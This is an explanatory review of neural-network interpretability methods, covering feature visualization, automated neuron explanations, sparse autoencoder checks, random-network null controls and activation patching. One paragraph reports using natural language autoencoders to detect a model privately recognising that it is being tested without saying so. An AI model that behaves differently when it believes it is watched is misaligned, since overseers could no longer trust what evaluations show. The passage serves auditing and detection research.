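*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, a method that treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and optimizes only how the waves line up. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), MACO's developers report that it beat two older methods on three measures: how plausible its images are for their category, how close they are to natural images, and how well other classifiers recognise them.

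*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moved further from the original idea of looking for the highest activation. It instead optimizes an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of about 50 real images, such as photographs of one category. For hidden units, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass in the background of many animal photographs doesn't appear in the visualization of an ear detector.

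They then tested whether classifiers could recognise the category that each visualization was supposed to show. These are their results for ResNet-50:

| Images | Recognised by ResNet-50 itself | Recognised by a separate network, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Method from *Feature Visualization* | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly | – | 69% |

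The low scores in the first two rows are another reason to distrust the older methods. The optimization raised the activation of the unit for the right category, but ResNet-50 usually ranked another category higher.

Görgün and colleagues report no result on Geirhos and colleagues' check. The closest they come is a map of ResNet-50's activations just before its output, for five breeds of dog. VITAL's images fall among the real photographs of the right breed, while those made by the method from *Feature Visualization* collapse to a single point away from all the photographs. The map covers only the end of the network, where even the older visualizations of InceptionV1 began to resemble photographs.

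VITAL would probably do better than older methods on the full check, but a good score would be less informative because VITAL explicitly optimizes for similar activations. The method also depends heavily on the real images it uses as references. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other categories to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting visualizations fell from 67% to 47%. ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9% of them, so the network's own classifications didn't reveal the contamination. For hidden units, the references are the image patches that activate the unit most, so VITAL would presumably reproduce Nanfack and colleagues' goldfish.

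Other recent methods use an image generator. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the generator Stable Diffusion produce a strongly activating image. Zhou and colleagues object that converting an image into a prompt loses information, especially for units inside the network. Their method, EnergyDPS, is meant to avoid this. The paper that introduced MACO also raises the older problem of distinguishing the network's contribution to the image from the generator's.

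It is unclear how the generator-based methods would score on the check, but they could easily score high even if their images misrepresented what a unit responds to. A network will probably process any realistic picture of a cow much like a photograph of a cow, whether or not the unit responds to cows. The altered networks would be a harder test, because their builders know what each unit does with photographs. A method would pass if it showed a feather for the feather unit and fail if it showed the donut.

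## Do example-based explanations of language models hold on new text?

Researchers often explain a unit in a language model with a short phrase, such as "song titles", after reading the sentences that activate the unit most. The phrase implies a prediction about every other sentence, including kinds of text the researchers never looked at. In 2021, a team at Google found that such predictions could fail badly.

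### One neuron in three kinds of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from four collections of text: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

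On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In the question-answering dataset, they described historical events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have found a clear explanation that failed on the other two.

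To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences, with two judging each set. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were the top ones for a neuron, the top ones for a random direction, or drawn at random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for 25 random neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
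| Top sentences for 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, though nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron is special. At least one of the two people saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, so someone working alone could be misled by the patterns they see.

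On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. This figure is rough because the published breakdown lists only five to eight neurons per corpus.

### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its 768 activation values. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore differ between corpora. Within each corpus, these sentences will also tend to resemble one another, because BERT places similar sentences close together. In support of this, the researchers found that the top sentences of neurons with a clear pattern overlapped more with sets of close neighbours than those of neurons without one. The overlap was very small in both groups, however, so it is hard to tell how much of the illusion this explains.

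They distinguish three ways in which the model might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes steadily more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept forms a cluster but has no direction. Sentences with equations might lie close together, for example, without any direction along which equations become steadily more common.

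They looked for directions by sorting each corpus by a neuron's activation, dividing it into five equal groups, and checking whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single corpus, this would happen by chance for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs, but it happened for 23% to 30%. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, so about one in fourteen of the trends found in one corpus held in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce across four corpora, which suggests that BERT has some global directions. The words with the most such trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", rather than words for topics like music or war.

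In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, all of one corpus's top ten sentences activated the neuron more strongly than the other's top ten. Even so, the corpus with the strongest activations may not show what the neuron really responds to, because a fifth corpus might contain a different kind of sentence that activates it more strongly still.

The experiment covers only one model and one kind of activation. The 768 numbers come from BERT's final layer, at a special marker that stands for the whole sentence, so they don't show how a neuron responds to individual words. The researchers looked at two earlier layers only informally. Their advice to test an explanation on several datasets is still sound, and following it takes little work.

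### Explanations written by a language model

Large language models have too many neurons for people to explain by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, using OpenAI's much larger GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run 50,000 pieces of text through the network and collect the 20 that most activate the neuron.
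2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activations, and ask it for a short explanation.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, only the explanation and some text, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the explanation's score.

More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI's summary of the work says that the vast majority scored poorly.

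A high score can also mislead, depending on the text used to calculate it. Take an invented neuron that GPT-4 has labelled "days of the week", and a corpus of 10,000 excerpts:

| Excerpts containing | Number | Actual activation | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wednesday" | 50 | 10 | Active |
| Another day | 250 | 0 | Active |
| "Philadelphia" | 150 | 4 | Inactive |
| None of these | 9,550 | 0 | Inactive |

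The top 20 excerpts all contain "Wednesday", so the label makes no mistakes on them. Over the whole corpus, it predicts activity in 300 excerpts and is correct for 50 of them. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is 17%. It identifies 50 of the 200 excerpts in which the neuron is active, so its recall is 25%. The top excerpts include neither the false positives, such as "Thursday", nor the missed cases that mention Philadelphia.

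Random excerpts alone make a poor test because most neurons are rarely active, so Bills and colleagues also scored explanations on a mixture of top and random text. A faulty label can still pass this test. If the test adds five random excerpts, there is an 82% chance that none contains another day or "Philadelphia" ($0.96^5$), in which case the label still gets a perfect score.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues made this objection and tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fitted each explanation and put them in sentences. To find missed cases, they searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron, then asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the explanation. Average precision was 64% and average recall 50%. The invented neuron resembles one in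 the paper labelled "days of the week", which was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labelled as responding to colour words, was inactive on "magenta".

These results show that a score of 0.8 doesn't make an explanation reliable, although the test was strict. Huang and colleagues counted any value above zero as an activation, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that such explanations covered most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between the original scores and their own. That correlation is weak evidence about scoring in general, because the team had selected only explanations that originally scored between 0.8 and 1.

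An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" has high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision but misses the cases after "won't". According to EleutherAI, the simulator's correlation favours the broad label, because a simulator that marks every "stop" can still score well.

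OpenAI found that explanations of neurons improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its explanations using the neurons' activations on them. It also warned that high-scoring explanations describe a correlation, so they might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Features at every level of activation

Researchers who turned to SAEs began to sample more of the activation range. Bricken and colleagues asked whether the supposed context is usually present when a feature is active (specificity) and whether the feature is usually active when the context is present (sensitivity). Huang and colleagues measured the same two rates, but called specificity the explanation's recall and sensitivity its precision.

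One feature responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Stronger activations were much more specific to Arabic script, which accounted for 98% of activations above 5 but only 25% of the weakest. The feature also missed some Arabic, including the prefix "al-" in five random examples. Another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places, so the two seem to respond to different parts of Arabic text.

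Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked features like this one because they were easier to analyse. A program can recognise Arabic from its characters, but it would be hard to write one that recognises text about fantasy games. Even their simple programs made mistakes. When the program for DNA sequences disagreed with the DNA feature, the researchers examined the examples and judged the feature correct in all but two cases. They may well be right, since a single space in a sequence could cause the program to make an error. But as with the disputed curves in InceptionV1, they corrected the test after seeing the result.

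To judge typical features, the researchers divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One researcher rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Stronger activations fitted the explanations better than weaker ones. These ratings are much better evidence than the Arabic feature for the claim that SAE features are clearer than neurons, though they depend on one person's judgement and exclude about 11% of the features as inactive or extremely rare.

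Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs with up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and again showed examples from evenly spaced intervals. Their best-known feature is labeled as responding to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique from outside Anthropic, objects that this label fits only very strong activations. These make up under 10% of the total, according to the critique's estimate by eye from Anthropic's graph. The median text that activates the feature is unrelated to the bridge, according to Anthropic's automated ratings.

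Showing the same number of examples from each of several evenly spaced intervals can hide this problem. If 90% of a feature's activations fall in the lowest of ten intervals, only a tenth of the examples shown will come from that interval. The critique recommends printing the share of activations in each interval, which would be an easy improvement.

A reader of the critique replied that strong activations matter more because they affect the model's predictions more. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. They admit they have no conclusive argument for larger models. The label's purpose also matters. A "code error" feature might work well for steering a model, but an alarm that went off whenever the feature was active would produce many false positives.

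### Writing new text to fit a description

Researchers can test a feature's description by having a language model write new text that fits it, rather than searching a corpus, and checking whether the feature activates. *Automated Interpretability* covers an early method of this kind, Summarize and Score, which measures how many standard deviations the new text raises a unit's activation. Its developers tested it on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew, and it recovered 88% of the descriptions. With heavy noise or a restricted set of texts to learn from, it recovered about 67%.

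*SAEExplainer* (2026) still uses this approach. It prompts a language model to write varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that clearly match a description and should strongly activate the feature. If the feature stays inactive, the test doesn't show whether the description is wrong or the feature is unreliable. The test also can't detect when the feature activates on text the description doesn't cover, because the model writes only sentences that match the description.

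Tian and colleagues gave the language model a feature's examples instead of its description. When they added automatically written descriptions in early trials, the new text became less likely to activate the feature. They believe the descriptions were sometimes too general, a problem EleutherAI had pointed out.

They also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, in seven types of SAE. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For instance, a "math" feature may stay inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate "algebra" feature. The examples for "math" would still all be about mathematics, so a reader couldn't tell from them that the feature misses algebra.

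### Case studies of single prompts

An attribution graph traces how features affect one another and the output while a model processes one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs for case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case study, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". By the end of that line, the model already represented possible rhymes for the second line, including "rabbit".

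Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that they present cases where the method succeeded, and estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Few papers include such an estimate, and it shows that these cases aren't typical. It is still hard to interpret, because the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying and didn't draw the prompts at random from ordinary use. The failures don't count against the individual findings, which are only that the model uses a certain mechanism on a certain prompt.

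Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the rhyming study on Claude Opus 4.6 with their own tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into English and back. Its descriptions of activations at the end of the poem's first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited one description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The study shows that the finding extends to another model, but it used the same couplet, so it didn't test other poems.

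### Descriptions of activations in plain English

NLAs and similar methods explain a single activation and not a unit, so they don't depend on top-activating examples. Since nobody knows what an activation encodes, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, researchers judge a description by how well the second half of the tool can rebuild the activation from it:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

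Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. But they had already reached 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on summaries of the input text, so a description of what the text is about can score fairly well.

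A description may also identify an activation without explaining it, as a postcode identifies a house. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. In an extreme case, the description would be a code that only the second half of the tool could read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so the tool seems to rely on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

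Many of the details are wrong, however. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that did not appear in it. Claims about general themes were correct more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the rebuilt activations improved. These checks cover only claims about the input text. Claims about the model's thinking, which matter most to an auditor, may have a different error rate.

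Researchers can test such claims indirectly by changing something that ought to affect the model's thinking. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 descriptions from each of many transcripts and flagged the transcript if any of them described the model as thinking it was being tested. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned a test. Rewriting the evaluations to seem more realistic left the rate the same or lowered it, as predicted, though several of the differences could be noise. The absolute rates mean little, because this rule would flag about 5% of transcripts even if only one description in a thousand were a false alarm.

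An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to insert the activations into a prompt beside a plain-language question. The question can give away the expected answer, a problem an NLA avoids because it receives no question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers don't indicate how certain they are.

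Any of these tools might also be basing its answers on the topic of the text, which a reader could identify without the tool. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks from earlier research, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a model could learn from the input alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their quantitative tests too.

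In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with this problem in mind. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, it answered more accurately when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. They conclude that the model has knowledge it can't or won't report. But the NLA, itself a language model, may instead draw inferences that Qwen3-8B never made. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone.

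In another test, the researchers examined whether the NLA's descriptions reveal what the model would have done under other conditions. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it got that last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to determine this from the NLA's description. Performance improved early in training, but neither further training nor changes to the method helped after that. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under other conditions.

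They also found that better reconstruction of activations doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions. All their scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

To reduce false claims, they added a reward for statements that a judge could verify from the text and a penalty for those it could show to be false. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward and penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which made them harder to prove wrong.

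## Would the method report the same finding in a network that learned nothing?

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs.

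A scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes (voxels), and the researchers ran a separate statistical test on each. With so many tests, some voxels will appear active by chance. Statisticians had corrections for this, but neuroscientists often left them out. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the active spots disappeared when the researchers reanalysed the scan with a correction.

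Interpretability researchers also run large numbers of tests. Suppose someone examines 50 directions in each of a language model's 12 layers, looking for ones whose activation correlates with whether a film review is positive. That makes 600 tests. If no direction has anything to do with sentiment, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the expected number of false positives is

$$600 \times 0.05 = 30$$

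If researchers test 600 directions for sentiment at the 5% level in a network that learned nothing, about 30 will pass by chance on average. A figure showing 30 "sentiment directions" could look very convincing. If the tests are independent, the chance that none pass is $0.95^{600}$, or about one in 23 trillion. Under the Bonferroni correction, each direction would have to pass at a level of 0.05/600, or about 0.008%, and probably none of the 30 would. Directions in the same network are often correlated, so false positives tend to occur together. The expected number is still 30, but one analysis might produce none and another 100, so researchers can't correct their total by subtracting 30.

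Méloux and colleagues produced the same kind of error in the language model BERT. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction.

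They also trained a probe on each layer, and the probes predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences they had not seen. Luck across many tests is unlikely to explain this second result, since each layer had only one probe. The probes probably worked because even a random network starts from the same vector every time it reads the word "awful", so its activations carry information about which words a review contains. Researchers have to compare the trained network with a random one to find out what training added.

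### Saliency maps and edge detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known early tests of this kind. The simplest saliency map colours each pixel of a picture by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that pixel. For a network that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so different weights give a different map.

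In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so a handwritten 7 might be labelled 3, then trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. This network could only guess on new pictures. A map that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one can't explain how the picture relates to its correct label.

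Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network. An outline of a bird will look like confirmation to someone who expects the network to recognise birds by their shape.

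Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, for example, roughly multiplies the gradient by the input picture. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape appears in the map even when the weights are random. When the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the maps from the trained and random networks looked alike. When they took the sign into account, the correlation between the maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

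These tests can rule a method out, but passing them is weak evidence that its maps are right. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and displayed the resulting noise would pass the first test.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

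- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input;
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that "dog" never looked the same twice.

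For each SAE, another language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each explanation alone to judge whether the marked tokens in a text had activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The paper's appendix lists scores for two randomly sampled features from each of eight layers. The sixteen features from the trained model average 0.85, and those from the random model with trained embeddings average 0.87. In the last two of those layers, the random model's features average 0.94 and the trained model's average 0.71.

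The samples are small, but this reversal probably occurs because simple features are easier to explain. One feature of the random model that got a perfect score responds to the ampersand. Features in the later layers of a trained model tend to respond to many different tokens, so a short phrase describes them less well. Heap and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which is zero when all of a feature's activation falls on one token and grows as the activation spreads over more. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that were both spread over many tokens and well explained. The comparison with random models therefore revealed a fault in the usual score and helped to find a measure that does detect training.

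The overlap does not occur in every model. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest this is because a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that most words are.

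Another control leaves the language model unchanged and randomizes part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with SAEs of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same to the encoder, which determines what activates each feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more.

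Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, whose features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for those of fully trained SAEs. Training could still change the soft-frozen directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

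The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. One type of SAE explained 85% of the variance in the model's activations when fully trained, and about 60% with either part frozen. On a test of whether changing features can edit one fact without disturbing others, trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 and those with frozen directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The exception was a test of how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. In one comparison, SAEs with frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often fit a concept by chance, as in the salmon study.

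### Counting random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher first chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. The next step is to make $B$ random versions of the network and apply exactly the same method to each. If $k$ of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

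$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ scores (its own and those of the $B$ random networks), so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. The p-value cannot be smaller than that. With 20 random networks, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the conventional 0.05. But the trained network then has to beat all of them, because a single tie raises the p-value to 0.095. With 100 random networks, as many as four could match or beat it and the p-value would still be below 0.05.

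Méloux and colleagues ran three probing experiments with 100 random networks each:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer does better | No layer does significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia 160M | Every layer does better | The final layers do significantly better |

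The third experiment kept the trained embeddings in the random networks. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Much of what looked like a map of the world was therefore already in the embeddings, but training the later layers improved it.

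The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might find it significant. Testing every layer also brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0042. Reaching that threshold requires at least 239 random networks, so no layer could have passed with 100. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the best layer in every network, trained or random, and comparing only those scores.

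Random networks need no training, and probes are quick. SAEs take much more computing, since each random network needs its own. Heap and colleagues spent about 70 hours of computing on each version of their largest model, so 20 random versions would take about 1,400 hours.

### Real structure in a random network

A positive result in a random network is not always an error. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, but a random network's activations depend on its input and can preserve much of it.

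Heap and colleagues show how this could happen with SAEs. Suppose the input is a combination of a few features, as in Peng and colleagues' theory, so that $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the features' directions and $z$ their strengths. A layer of random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths $z$ are the same and still mostly zero, so an SAE could correctly recover them from a network that had learned nothing. Real networks also replace negative values with zero, or do something similar, between layers. In small experiments, this seemed to preserve the structure and perhaps sharpen it, though Heap and colleagues don't know which effect explains their main result.

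The architecture also contributes structure to a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues found that several saliency methods highlight edges in a network with just one random convolutional filter, because the filter's response changes abruptly wherever the image does. They accept that a map that ignores the weights might still provide some information about the architecture.

A positive result in a random network may therefore be correct or mistaken, depending on the claim. It may be true of both the trained and the random network that parts of speech can be read from a given layer. To claim that the trained network learned to represent parts of speech, researchers need to show a difference between the two, and the size of that difference matters more than the trained network's score. Méloux and colleagues likewise note that their own results don't show that the other layers of BERT lack information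 about parts of speech.

A null control can also remove too much. Training changes a network in many ways at once, so beating a fully random network shows only that some of those changes mattered. Researchers can narrow this down with controls that destroy less:

| Null control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Randomize all the weights | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Keep the embeddings and randomize the rest | Did the later layers add anything to the embeddings? |
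| Randomize one block of layers | Does the finding depend on what that block learned? |
| Use a partly trained network | How much training does the finding require? |
| Train the network on shuffled labels | Does the finding depend on the true link between inputs and labels? |
| Shuffle the labels given to a probe | Could the probe do as well by fitting chance patterns? |
| Rotate a layer's activations at random | Are the original units special, or would other directions do as well? |
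| Feed in a new random vector for each token | Does the method give high scores to noise? |
| Freeze part of an SAE at random values | Did the SAE have to learn that part? |

The random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues compared with BERT's neurons answered much the same question as a rotation.

### Passing the controls and failing another test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines what a method has established once it rejects every null. In the paper's first experiment on neural networks, a standard similarity score called linear CKA fails to reject one. The experimenters fitted a linear map that converts one Pythia model's activations into another's, then rotated the map at random. The rotated map predicted the second model's activations worse than guessing their average. But CKA stayed at 0.61, because it compares the two sets of activations and never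 uses the map. Collecting more data would therefore not help CKA distinguish a correct map from a wrong one.

In the second case, which tested SAE features, all the nulls failed, as they should. The experimenters trained SAEs on four layers across two Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token that its activity best predicted. A feature's enrichment is how many times more common that token is after the feature has been active than in the text overall. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4. In each layer, the experimenters also tested four nulls: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates scrambled, the same feature's direction with noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 nulls had an enrichment of 1.2 or less.

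They then took the 150 most enriched features in each layer and removed each one's contribution from the model's activations on text they had not used for labelling. If a feature helps the model predict "the", removing it should harm predictions of "the" more than predictions of other tokens. Of the 405 features they could test against matched controls, 45% met this standard, compared with only 0.5% of the controls, which were about equally active features with different labels. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the strongly enriched features failed the test.

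Some of these failures might come from the ablation test itself. To check, the experimenters removed directions calculated to affect the prediction of a particular token. This positive control didn't work in the larger model, where removing the directions often had the wrong effect. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the enriched features. Insensitivity can't explain a gap that large unless the features' real effects are much weaker than those of the calculated directions. The experimenters also tried activating features where they were normally inactive, and 30% of the features failed both tests.

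The experimenters made some of the choices behind these figures after seeing results. They had fixed a plan on 1 September 2026, and their first run supported 46% of the enriched features and 7% of the controls. They then changed how they split the data, labelled features and removed them, among other things. The main result barely changed, which is reassuring, but the rate for the controls fell to 0.5%. They report all this and concede that their nulls were too easy. Even the noisy copies kept almost none of the original features' enrichment, which was between 137 and 187.

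A harder null would keep a feature's activations but replace its direction in the dictionary with a random one. Enrichment depends only on when a feature is active, so this null feature would get the same enrichment score as the real one. Removing the null feature would take away a random direction, and there is little reason to expect that to harm one token's predictions in particular.

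## Can interventions single out one explanation?

If removing part of a network lowers its accuracy, the network relied on that part, but there are usually several possible explanations of what the part does. Hu and colleagues distinguish four claims that researchers can easily confuse when interpreting such a result. In a task called indirect object identification, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went shopping, and Tom handed a coffee to". A good model answers "Anna", which it could do by finding the repeated name and choosing the other one.

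- Information is present if a probe can read it from the activations. A probe might detect, for example, whether the repeated name came first or second.
- The model uses the information if changing it alters later computation.
- A component is causally relevant if interfering with it alters the model's behaviour.
- A component's causal role is the operation it performs, such as steering later parts of the model away from the repeated name.

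A system can contain information that isn't useful to it. Scientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

Showing that a component is causally relevant also doesn't establish what it does. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disturbs other circuits downstream, so the immediate effect doesn't reveal the region's own function. They recommend stating the operation a component supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

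### Three ways to swap activations

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe it with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component its stored activation.
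3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If swapping a component's activation between two prompts about different monuments changes the model's answer, the component carries something that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. That could be the city, the country or the name of the monument, and a single swap isn't enough to determine which.

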